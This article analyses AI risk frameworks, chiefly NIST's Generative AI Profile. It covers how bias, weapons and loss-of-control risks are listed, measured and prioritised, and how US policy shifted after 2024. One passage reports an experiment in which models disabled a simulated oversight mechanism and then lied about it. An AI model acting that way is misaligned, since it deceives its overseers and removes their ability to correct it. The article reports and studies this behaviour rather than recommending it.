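# AI risk frameworks that list algorithmic bias alongside weapons and loss-of-control risks

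## What a combined risk framework is and how a listed risk gets attention

A combined risk framework is a single document that sets a process for managing both the harm that AI already does and the catastrophes it might cause. People have already documented present harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Catastrophic risks are possible events with mass casualties or comparable damage, and their likelihood is often uncertain. The United States, the European Union, the G7 and China have all issued documents that cover both in some form. Some US states have preferred to write separate laws.

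The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurements and standards, includes both bias and weapons in a list of twelve AI risks. The list appears in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. The first entry, "CBRN Information or Capabilities", refers to easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The sixth, "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", includes stereotyped output and systems that work better for some groups of people than for others. The risks are listed alphabetically, not ranked.

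Listing algorithmic bias alongside weapons can look odd. The weapons entry concerns help with mass killing, while the bias entry includes, among many other things, an image generator that draws too few women when a user asks for judges. Researchers who study pathogens also have different training and use different tests from those who study stereotypes. A reader could reasonably wonder whether the list trivializes weapons or makes discrimination seem minor by comparison.

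### Bias, weapons and loss of control

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats, or performs for, different groups of people. For example, NIST reports that text-to-image models underrepresent women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users request pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges. A language model may also work less well in a language other than English, and people who trust it anyway can end up worse off than if they had used no AI.

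NIST chose that comparison with "no AI at all" deliberately. It acknowledges in a footnote that when the harm is a disparity between groups, people disagree about the right baseline, and so about when a disparity counts as harm. It therefore picks examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without the system. Even for a well-documented risk, then, researchers can agree on the size of a gap and still disagree about what to compare it with.

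CBRN risk works differently, because somebody has to intend the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as intentional misuse, in which a malicious actor uses a capable model to carry out an attack more effectively. For example, a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus might ask a chatbot why the cell cultures keep dying. When NIST wrote its list in 2024, the available studies had found that language models gave such a person little more help than a search engine would. The evidence has since changed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The report, which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, also says that several developers released models with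 extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Experts disagree more about loss of control than about any other catastrophic risk. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. This is still far from a system that nobody can stop. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

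NIST's twelve entries do not include loss of control because the agency covered only risks with an existing evidence base and set aside speculative ones from more advanced future systems. Bengio and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice. They narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other assessments such as a United Nations panel's, and dropped bias, which the 2025 edition had covered.

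### What it takes to measure each risk

A researcher can usually measure bias by running the system itself, for example by requesting a thousand pictures of judges and counting who appears in them, or by giving the same test in English and Swahili and comparing the scores. Researchers can't measure weapons risk by having volunteers build a weapon, because the law and international treaties restrict such work and publishing the results could help an attacker. They therefore rely on what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones.

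The largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows how much labor that takes. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. Roughly half had only the internet, while the others also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

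Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and there were hints of one. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an after-the-fact analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI making success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

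Computer-based tests show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from approximately 5% to over 17%. Both this result and the laboratory trial's can be right, since answering questions and keeping cells alive are different skills. But a company that relied on the computer-based test would rate the danger far higher than one that relied on the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about newer models.

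The harms also differ in their timing and victims. A biased screening tool harms applicants one at a time over years, and the people it harms belong to particular groups and may never have used the tool themselves. A biological attack would be a single event that could strike almost anyone. A company can release a biased system, monitor complaints and correct it, but taking the same approach to a weapons risk would mean waiting for an attack before acting.

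### The ordinary cycle of risk management

Combined frameworks manage all of these risks with processes that organizations already use for fires, fraud and bad debts. A standard reference is ISO 31000, a 2018 guideline from the International Organization for Standardization. According to iTeh Standards' *Risk management*, a summary of the guideline, an organization sets its scope and criteria, then identifies, analyzes and evaluates its risks, treats them, and keeps monitoring. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the Generative AI Profile builds on, groups similar work under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

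Suppose a company about to release a chatbot identifies two risks: the chatbot might help someone culture a pathogen, and it might give worse medical advice in Swahili than in English. The company assesses how likely each is and how bad the result would be, then decides whether it can accept that level of risk. If it can't, it mitigates the risk, perhaps by filtering pathogen questions and adding Swahili training data, and after release it monitors whether the fixes keep working.

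The assessment step rests on a definition of risk that combines likelihood with severity. NIST calls risk a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one chance in 100,000 each year that a model helps cause an attack that kills a million people:

1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.

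If the chance is one in ten million, the answer falls to 0.1 expected deaths a year, or one per decade. No existing data could show which guess is closer. To rank this risk against a hiring tool that will almost certainly turn away 2,000 qualified applicants this year, somebody must choose a probability that nobody knows and then decide how many lost jobs equal one lost life. Governments that score national emergencies face the same difficulty.

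Deciding what is acceptable involves even more discretion. eCampusOntario's open textbook *ISO 31000:2018* describes this evaluation step as applying criteria to settle a risk's significance and priority, but somebody has to supply those criteria. NIST explained in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the parent framework that it is now revising, that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear. Where no law or professional rule sets a limit, the organization should define a reasonable one itself. So two companies can follow the same cycle with equal care, find the same gap between English and Swahili, and reach opposite decisions about release.

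### Two research communities and one document

Two groups of researchers study the risks in a combined list. AI ethics researchers study injustice and other tangible harms, especially bias, fairness and the social effects of systems in use. AI safety researchers try to anticipate dangers from what models can do, including catastrophic ones. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a continuing struggle between the two fields over attention, public awareness and funding, and find that most papers in each field never mention the other. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of future existential threats obscures the harm that present systems cause. To them, a shared document looks like a way for speculative dangers to gain the credibility of proven ones and then draw funding away from them. Safety researchers worry that a risk that could kill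 millions will become one of a dozen items, and that people using the framework will start with whichever risks are easiest to measure.

One practical argument for a single document is that a company has one board and one budget, and separate lists leave nobody responsible for comparing the risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October bulletin on draft guidance, makes this argument about technology risks in general. It recommends gathering risks as different as privacy, supply chains and "super intelligence" into one portfolio so that executives can divide resources among them. The argument is sound up to a point, but it assumes that executives will divide the resources, and having a single list doesn't ensure that they will.

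### Four questions to ask of any listed risk

An entry on a list may change what a company does or change nothing. Four questions separate the cases:

1. Does the framework name the risk?
2. Must anyone assess it?
3. Can the result trigger safeguards or stop a release?
4. Does the risk get staff and money?

The Generative AI Profile lists both bias and weapons information as risks, but its parent framework is voluntary, so neither document requires a company to assess either one. A duty to assess a risk draws more attention to it than listing alone, because someone has to examine the risk and usually has to leave a written result.

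A trigger goes further by requiring a developer to add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a defined test result or capability level. Anthropic's policy, for example, ties stricter safeguards to thresholds for weapons-related knowledge and ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, testing of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 did not establish that the model had crossed those thresholds, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would establish that it had, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards. A comparable trigger for bias would require specifying a test and the size of the gap between groups that would hold up a release.

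NIST's 2023 framework advises organizations to stop developing and deploying an AI system where "severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risks. Severe discrimination could meet that description as easily as a weapons risk. But the framework gives no test or numerical threshold for deciding when a risk is this serious, and following the advice is voluntary.

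Staff and money are the hardest to judge from outside, since frameworks rarely include budgets or job titles. They can also exceed or fall short of what the text calls for. A company may employ a large fairness team that no law requires, or publish a commitment on catastrophic risk and assign only two people to it.

### Balanced attention and the lowest common denominator

People who want a combined framework to be "balanced" can mean different things. The crudest meaning is equal pages, tests and staff for every risk. NIST plainly does not intend that, since its guidance is that "not all AI risks are the same" and that the highest risks in a given setting call for the most urgent and thorough work. On this view, effort should be proportional to likelihood and severity. That is sensible, but it has the same problem as the arithmetic above, because a budget based on a guess at the probability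 of an attack is also a guess.

Equal standing is a more useful meaning. Each risk gets an assessment by a method that suits it, an openly made decision about whether the remaining danger is acceptable, and someone with the authority to act on that decision. Spending can then differ widely without being unfair. Counting the women in a batch of generated pictures costs little, while a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran takes a laboratory a summer. A company that spends ten times as much on testing for weapons risk as on testing for bias has not necessarily neglected bias. But if it never tested for bias, it cannot defend the omission as proportionate, because it has no assessment of the risk to base that claim on.

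The other worry about shared documents is that they end up requiring only what every party would accept. In a negotiation, for example, fairness advocates might want companies to publish error rates for each group of users, while safety researchers want a capability threshold that halts a release. If companies resist the error rates and other participants call the threshold speculative, both demands could be dropped, leaving only a request to document risks and consider mitigations. Some of NIST's wording is similarly weak. In the Generative AI Profile, organizations "may additionally wish" to allocate resources according to severity and likelihood, which a company could endorse while spending nothing on either risk.

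Combining the lists does not have to lead to this outcome. One document can require only the makers of hiring tools to report error rates by group, and only the developers of the most capable models to provide a biosecurity evaluation. Getting both requirements into the text is harder than getting one in, because the drafters have to win two arguments, often against different opponents.

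## What NIST's Generative AI Profile asks firms to do

The Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks and suggests 212 actions for managing them. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses, so readers can compare its advice on bias with its advice on weapons. NIST suggests many more ways to measure bias than weapons risks, but it doesn't put the bias label on any of its actions about halting a system or approving a release.

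### The framework behind the profile

The parent framework has four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture. In Map, a company describes the setting in which people will use its system, including who might be hurt and how badly. NIST expects a company that has finished mapping to know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the system. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what the company does about the results, including how it divides its resources.

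These functions contain 72 numbered subcategories, each a short statement of a desired outcome. The outcome in Measure 2.11, for example, is that an organization has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. The subcategory does not specify which tests to run.

A profile fills in such details for a particular setting or technology. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples of settings that could have one. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the agency released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. The Generative AI Profile covers a technology instead of an industry, so a bank, a hospital and a model developer could all use it, but each would have to work out which actions apply to it.

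The profile has actions for only 49 of the 72 subcategories. The missing ones include Manage 1.1, deciding whether development or deployment should proceed, and Manage 1.2, ranking risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. NIST concentrated on governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where content came from), and says it may add other subcategories later. The parent framework's advice on the missing steps still applies, but a company that read only the profile would find many tests and little help deciding which matter most.

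### The twelve risks

In shortened form, the list runs:

1. **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge or designs for these weapons.
2. **Confabulation:** confident false statements, often called hallucinations.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** threats and incitement, as well as advice on self-harm or crime.
4. **Data privacy:** leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it.
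5. **Environmental impacts:** damage from the heavy use of computing resources.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenization:** stereotypes, unequal performance between groups, and output that is too uniform.
7. **Human-AI configuration:** people who trust a system too much, avoid a useful one or become emotionally entangled with it.
8. **Information integrity:** false or misleading content on a large scale.
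9. **Information security:** help for hackers, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including sexual images of children and intimate images of adults who did not consent.
12. **Value chain and component integration:** data and software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked.

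In a footnote, NIST suggests that these risks could be grouped into malfunctions of the model, misuse by people, and effects on society. Bias falls under malfunction and CBRN under misuse, while data privacy appears in all three groups.

### How NIST describes weapons risk and bias

The longer CBRN entry is mostly about what might happen. It opens with "In the future, GAI [generative AI] may enable malicious actors". Much of the relevant biology and chemistry is already public, and NIST worries that a language model could help someone without scientific training analyze and combine it. NIST bases its finding that models gave little help beyond a search engine on studies by OpenAI and by RAND, a policy research organization. It adds that anyone making a weapon would still need expertise, materials and equipment. A separate paragraph covers biological and chemical design tools, which are specialized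 systems trained on scientific data. These tools might help design new harmful agents in ways that a chatbot could not.

The bias entry describes systems that people already use. NIST links to two Bloomberg investigations, one into AI-generated images and one into racial discrimination in hiring with OpenAI's GPT. It also reports that some image generators have difficulty avoiding stereotypes even when the user specifically asks for something else.

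A good part of the bias entry is about homogenization, which has little to do with discrimination in the ordinary sense. One example is model collapse, in which developers train a model too heavily on the output of other models and unusual cases disappear from what it produces. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organizations make decisions with the same model and so fail in the same way. If every large employer in a city used the same screening model, a flaw in it could lead all of them to reject the same applicant.

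For both weapons and bias, NIST asks what AI adds to a world without it. For weapons, it compares AI with what a person could do using a search engine. For bias, it compares outcomes with AI to outcomes without it, which is a demanding standard for calling a disparity a harm. If a medical chatbot helps English speakers a great deal and Swahili speakers a little, both groups are better off than before, so the gap is not an unambiguous harm in NIST's sense. NIST still suggests that companies measure the quality of service for each group.

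NIST's conclusion about weapons is now out of date, given what developers and evaluators have reported since 2025, although the trial by Hong and colleagues leaves the size of the danger uncertain. NIST did limit its statement to models available at the time of the studies. But the July 2024 version of the profile is still the only one on NIST's framework page, and a company that relied on it alone could easily overlook the date.

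### Priorities left to the company

Neither the alphabetical list nor the optional advice on allocating resources ranks the risks, so NIST leaves that job to each company.

The parent framework comes closest to ranking risks in its passage on safety, where NIST writes that risks of serious injury or death "call for the most urgent prioritization". Taken literally, this puts helping someone build a biological weapon well ahead of producing stereotyped pictures of judges. It would also put some kinds of bias near the top, since a diagnostic system that fails for one group of patients can kill people. A company that ranked its risks by the names on NIST's list would miss those kinds of bias.

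The profile's action on keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks does not provide the missing ranking, because NIST gives it only the bias and homogenization label, and the examples are model collapse and algorithmic monoculture. Another action involves ranking risks by likelihood and impact, but only for harms such as deepfakes and tampered content.

The parent framework advises companies to stop where "catastrophic risks are present". In the profile, NIST instead suggests that they reevaluate their risk tolerance where "large-scale risks could occur". This advice can apply before a risk is present, but reevaluating a tolerance is a weaker response than stopping. NIST separately suggests that companies "devise a plan to halt" any system that poses an unacceptable risk.

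### Loss of control and the "speculative" line

NIST excluded speculative risks from the profile, yet it acknowledges in the CBRN entry that the AI tools of the time lacked some of the capabilities described there. It most likely included the entry because researchers had already tested by 2024 whether AI could help people with weapons, even though they had found little evidence that it could. The profile has no comparable entry for loss of control.

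A few of the actions come close to addressing loss of control. NIST suggests protocols to ensure that a company can deactivate a system, and criteria for deciding when to do so. It also includes "autonomous agents" in a list of security threats, between reverse engineering and model theft, without explaining the danger. The deactivation measures would help with a chatbot that starts giving out customers' addresses, but they depend on the system staying off once someone switches it off. NIST suggests no test for whether a model would evade or disable oversight.

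That gap is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2024. NIST required evidence of a risk before including it, and the experiment in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism provides some evidence of loss-of-control risk, though it does not establish that people will lose control of AI.

### Counting the suggested actions

The table below sorts the profile's actions by label and function. It counts an action once under each of its labels, so the rows overlap, and it combines labels that NIST words slightly differently.

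| Label | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 15 | 14 | 30 | 14 | 73 |
| Human-AI configuration | 14 | 10 | 23 | 11 | 58 |
| Harmful bias and homogenization | 12 | 9 | 24 | 12 | 57 |
| Information security | 16 | 6 | 19 | 10 | 51 |
| CBRN | 13 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| *All 212 actions* | *58* | *39* | *72* | *43* | *212* |

Nearly twice as many actions are labeled for bias as for CBRN, and 14 carry both labels. One of these 14 is to check training data for harmful bias and weapons information, among other things. Every action with the CBRN label also has at least one other label, whereas 13 actions are labeled only for bias. Most of the advice on weapons is therefore general advice about security or dangerous content that also applies to weapons.

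About 42% of the bias actions come under Measure, compared with 29% of the CBRN actions. Govern contains 42% of the CBRN actions but only 21% of the bias actions. The Govern actions with a CBRN label include the plan to halt a system, the minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on release, and protection for whistleblowers who report a violation of the law or a danger to the public. None of these has a bias label, although discrimination is often illegal too.

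The totals are only a rough guide, because the actions vary greatly in size. One action on fairness assessment includes field tests with different groups, adversarial prompting, several statistical metrics and hand-checking a sample of live traffic, while another consists of drawing up terms of service. The bias total also includes actions about model collapse, such as checking how much of the training data came from other models. Information integrity leads the table largely because content provenance was one of the topics NIST chose to concentrate on.

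Some of the labeling also looks careless. NIST gave only the bias label to an action on keeping redundant copies of data and model weights, and only the information integrity label to an action on documenting every risk that nobody can measure. One action has the label "Civil Rights violations", which is not among the twelve risks. So the missing bias labels on the stopping actions may be an oversight rather than a judgment that bias should never hold up a release, though a company following the labels would get the same advice either way.

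Counting the actions shows where NIST had suggestions to make, but not how serious it considered each risk or how much companies spend on it.

### Two actions in an invented company

Suppose a company with 300 employees trains its own language model. It sells the model to employers as a tool for sorting job applications and offers the public a chatbot.

For the hiring tool, the company follows the action on fairness assessment. NIST suggests measuring performance across demographic groups and names several metrics. One is demographic parity, which requires that the tool recommend the same share of each group. Another is equal opportunity, which requires that it recommend the same share of the *qualified* people in each group. The company tests the tool on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with these invented results:

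| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants recommended | 320 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 0 | 0 |

The tool recommends 32% of group A and 24% of group B, so it misses demographic parity by eight percentage points. But it satisfies equal opportunity, because it recommends 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups (320 of 400 and 240 of 300). These results are useful, but NIST says to apply such metrics "where appropriate" and gives no limit for an acceptable gap, so the company must still decide which metric to rely on. A manager who wants to release the tool can point to the second result. A colleague might reply that group B has fewer qualified applicants on paper only because earlier employers turned its members away.

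For the chatbot, the company turns to an action labeled CBRN, which calls for writing a test plan and a response policy before developing a highly capable model. NIST names ready-made tests for bias, such as Winogender Schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, but it names none for weapons and suggests that companies evaluate "novel methods" of measurement. It does recommend involving national security professionals where a system may raise such risks.

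The company therefore pays biosecurity specialists to write 200 questions about harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones. It decides in advance that if the model beats the average specialist, it will not release the chatbot to the public until it has added filters and outside testers have tried to get around them. Months later the model beats the average specialist, so the company delays the release. The company chose this cutoff itself, just as it chose the fairness metric, but it set the cutoff before anyone knew the score and specified what it would do if the model exceeded it.

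The company could have treated the hiring gap in the same way, by deciding beforehand that a gap of more than five points would delay the tool. The profile leaves room for this, since one action on comparing a system's output with the company's risk tolerance carries both the CBRN and bias labels. But a company that worked through the profile label by label would find the idea of a release threshold under CBRN but not under bias.

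If the company buys its model from another developer, it cannot write a test plan before training begins. It might instead follow NIST's suggestion to review the system card, in which the developer reports its tests and safeguards, and then reassess the risks after adapting the model. The company still has to test for bias itself, because the original developer cannot know who will apply for the jobs.

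### Whether companies use the profile

Researchers do not seem to have published any study of how companies use the profile, so outsiders cannot tell how many have carried out any of its 212 actions. The closest evidence is a broader survey of more than 1,200 businesses worldwide by the insurance broker Gallagher, reported in Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026). About 62% had given their employees AI training, but 43% had no formal framework for managing AI risk. The survey covered frameworks of any kind, so it does not show how many businesses use NIST's, or whether those with a framework follow it.

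NIST said in 2023 that it would work with others to develop metrics and evaluate the parent framework's effectiveness. It encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had improved their risk management. NIST also links to examples from organizations that use the framework. These examples can show that it is usable, but organizations that abandoned it have little reason to contribute one.

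Companies need clear responsibilities and incentives to manage risk well. NIST wrote that using its voluntary framework alone "will not lead to these changes", which depend on commitment from senior managers. Some US state laws now refer to the framework, which gives companies in those states a legal reason to read it.

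## How the NIST list was drafted and how US policy narrowed after 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, instructed NIST to write the Generative AI Profile. The order covered both civil rights and national security, and the profile listed both bias and weapons. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 2024 profile has stayed on NIST's website. New federal policy has since concentrated on national security, and in 2026 mostly on hacking.

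### An order with two aims

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) sets eight "guiding principles and priorities" for federal agencies, the first being that AI must be safe and secure. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption among the order's other concerns.

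Biden assigned agencies work on both algorithmic bias and weapons risks. For example, he told the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on preventing discrimination when they use AI in hiring, and the White House science office to develop a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a virus.

Biden's executive order placed its firmest demand on developers of the largest "dual-use foundation models", who had to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The order defined these as large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, and it gave three examples: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third is a loss-of-control risk, which is missing from NIST's twelve entries. In a footnote to the profile, NIST quotes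 the technical half of the order's definition, including the minimum of "tens of billions of parameters", but leaves out the three examples.

In his executive order, Biden gave NIST 270 days to develop the profile, a generative AI companion to its existing framework, and did not specify which risks it should cover. The instruction was in the order's section on safety and security, separate from the section on civil rights. But the existing framework already listed managing harmful bias as a feature of trustworthy AI, so a companion to it could hardly have left bias out.

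### From the April draft to the July text

NIST had set up a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, four months before the order. Members met in a virtual workspace and discussed the four topics that the profile's advice focuses on. NIST published a draft in April 2024 and invited comments. Its editorial board approved the final text on July 25, and NIST released it the next day, the last of the 270 days the order allowed.

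The two versions differ in several ways:

| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested actions | More than 400 | 212 |
| Working group's process | "Consensus-driven", open, transparent and collaborative | Open, transparent and collaborative |
| Name of the weapons entry | CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Materials covered besides weapons | "Other dangerous biological materials" | "Other dangerous materials or agents" |
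| Monitoring AI's usefulness for weapons planning | Models "should be carefully monitored" | Assessments "would be enhanced by monitoring" |
| Name of the bias entry | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

NIST cut the number of actions roughly in half, to 212, but the totals don't show how much advice it dropped and how much it merged. A company with one compliance officer would still find 212 actions a lot to handle.

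The removal of "consensus-driven" is harder to interpret. NIST still calls the parent framework a "consensus resource" developed over 18 months with more than 240 organizations. The final text does not explain the change. Members of the working group may have disagreed about the profile, or NIST may have decided that the phrase was inaccurate for a group that offered input on a text written by its own staff.

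The bias entry became more specific, separating advice on unequal treatment from advice on insults. In the draft, it opened with toxic and hateful speech. NIST moved that material into the entry on dangerous and violent content and added "hateful" to that entry's title. (One footnote in the final text still uses the draft title, "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations".) The new definition of bias begins with the amplification of "historical, societal, and systemic biases" and mentions discrimination as a possible result.

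The new name also moved bias from eleventh on the list to sixth, simply because "Harmful" comes before "Toxicity" in the alphabet.

In the weapons entry, NIST extended the definition from information to "design capabilities". This fits specialized biological and chemical design tools better, since a tool that proposes a new toxin does more than retrieve facts. NIST also toned down its description of those tools. The draft warned that an AI system might "infer how to create novel biohazards or chemical weapons". The final text says that such tools "may augment design capabilities" and that it will be important to assess their potential for harm as they improve.

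### What biosecurity researchers requested

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons, sent NIST detailed comments on the draft in June 2024. Its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* welcomed the inclusion of CBRN risks but argued that "CBRN Information" was both too broad and too narrow.

It was too broad because most information about dangerous organisms is harmless in practice. General facts about the bacterium that causes anthrax, for instance, are relevant to a weapon, but vets also need them because the disease occurs naturally. The researchers also objected to "dangerous biological materials", which could cover both a pathogen that could start a pandemic and a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction.

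It was too narrow because AI might help with much more than finding facts. The center cited laboratory robots that could make a pathogen from scratch without a person learning anything. It also worried that a model could tutor a novice through the practical difficulties of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues later tested something close to this in their laboratory trial, with inconclusive results.

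The center wanted NIST to rename the category "CBRN Capabilities", separate the four kinds of weapons, or both. It argued that biological and chemical design tools were advancing quickly while radiological and nuclear ones were not, and that each would need different safeguards. It also complained that the draft's CBRN actions concentrated on keeping weapons information out of training data, and asked for advice covering every stage from before training to after release.

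NIST met some of these requests. It added "or Capabilities" to the name, but kept "Information" and left the four kinds of weapons together. The final profile still includes checks on training data, but NIST also suggests evaluating a model's risky capabilities before release and continuing to do so afterwards, which covers much of what the center wanted on timing. Instead of narrowing the phrase "dangerous biological materials," NIST broadened it even further to "dangerous materials or agents."

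The center had also asked NIST to set priorities. It named two dangers as extraordinarily important to manage: AI could make it much easier to bring back extinct or laboratory-only viruses that could start a pandemic, or to create new pathogens that could do so. Since organizations have limited resources, the researchers wrote, they should start with unacceptable risks like these instead of assessing every possible misuse of biology. NIST's final CBRN entry does not mention pandemics or specify which biological risk companies should examine first. Safety researchers often complain about long lists of risks, and the center applied that complaint within the weapons entry, where a company could work through every action and still spend most of its time on minor hazards.

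The researchers had less success changing how NIST described the evidence. They pointed out that in OpenAI's study, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning a biological attack, though the differences were not statistically significant. They also noted that nobody had tested models trained specifically on virology papers, or language models together with biological design tools. NIST's finding of "minimal assistance" was a fair summary of the results, but a small study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

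They had also recommended that NIST consult an interim scientific report on advanced AI, the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*. The interim report came out in May 2024, after NIST's draft. NIST cited it in the final profile for a way of grouping the twelve risks, not for its account of biological dangers.

None of this proves that the center caused the changes. NIST says public comments informed the profile, but the final text does not link specific edits to commenters, and others may have made the same requests. The center also commented only on biological risks, so its letter does not show what civil-rights groups or software companies wanted from the bias entry.

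### Separate guidance on misuse

NIST issued the profile on July 26, 2024, as one of four guidance documents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk Management Guidance*, a law firm's summary, three were final and one was a draft for comment. The draft came from the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, and dealt only with the misuse of dual-use foundation models.

The institute wrote this guidance for developers of such models, while the profile is for any organization that builds or uses generative AI. The guidance recommended that developers estimate the potential for misuse before building a model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and make sure they had managed it before release. A second draft in January 2025 added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks.

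NIST was already using both approaches in 2024. It put weapons and bias on one list for everyone, and wrote a separate, longer document for the few companies that could create the most serious weapons risks. Both were voluntary, but a developer could follow the specialized document without sorting through advice on copyright and model collapse. The AI Safety Institute issued no equivalent for bias, though other parts of NIST had published separate research on it.

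### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended both developers' duty to report on their most powerful models and the instructions on discrimination, because the same order contained both.

The profile survived because NIST had already published it as guidance and did not withdraw it. The parent framework had a firmer basis than the profile, which came from an order that Trump could revoke. Congress had directed NIST to produce the framework in a 2020 law, as NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) explains, and only Congress could repeal that law.

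Three days later, Trump signed his own order, which gave his advisers 180 days to submit an action plan for AI (reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Before they finished, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that the center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and did not include bias among its examples.

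The AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change from the parent framework. It also directed the renamed center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, much as Biden's order had done. Some of the work on weapons therefore continued under Trump, who had revoked its original mandate, but his advisers did not revive the work on discrimination in the same way.

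"Bias" remained a federal concern in another sense. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a July 2025 order that prevents federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The order concerns political slant, so a model could satisfy it and still recognize speech less accurately in one dialect than in another. But unlike NIST's advice, the order affects what the government buys, which gives companies a financial reason to take it seriously.

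### How far the deletions could go

The Action Plan's effect on NIST's advice on bias depends on how literally NIST reads the instruction. One obvious candidate for deletion is a sentence in the parent framework that calls for organizations to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. NIST could remove it and leave Measure 2.11, the outcome on fairness and bias, in place. A company could still test whether its hiring tool rejects too many qualified women, even if the framework no longer covered the diversity of its own staff.

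In the parent framework, NIST warns that uncontrolled AI systems can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". An official who took a broader reading, and treated any concern with unequal outcomes as a reference to diversity policy, might remove both that warning and the fairness tests.

The Action Plan's instruction refers to the parent framework and does not mention the Generative AI Profile. If NIST applied the same deletions to the profile, the information integrity entry would need the most rewriting, because misinformation is one of its main subjects. The environmental entry covers energy use and carbon emissions and does not contain the words "climate change". The word "diversity" appears once in the bias entry, where it means variety in a model's output. A literal edit could therefore leave most of the profile's advice on bias unchanged, and the weapons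 entry would need no changes.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan. The NIST framework page says only that the 2023 version "is being revised", and a notice on a companion site says that "a revised version is in progress". The published text still includes "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, so the instruction has not yet changed what the framework says about bias. It may already have made companies more hesitant to build programs around text that could be removed, but there is no good evidence either way.

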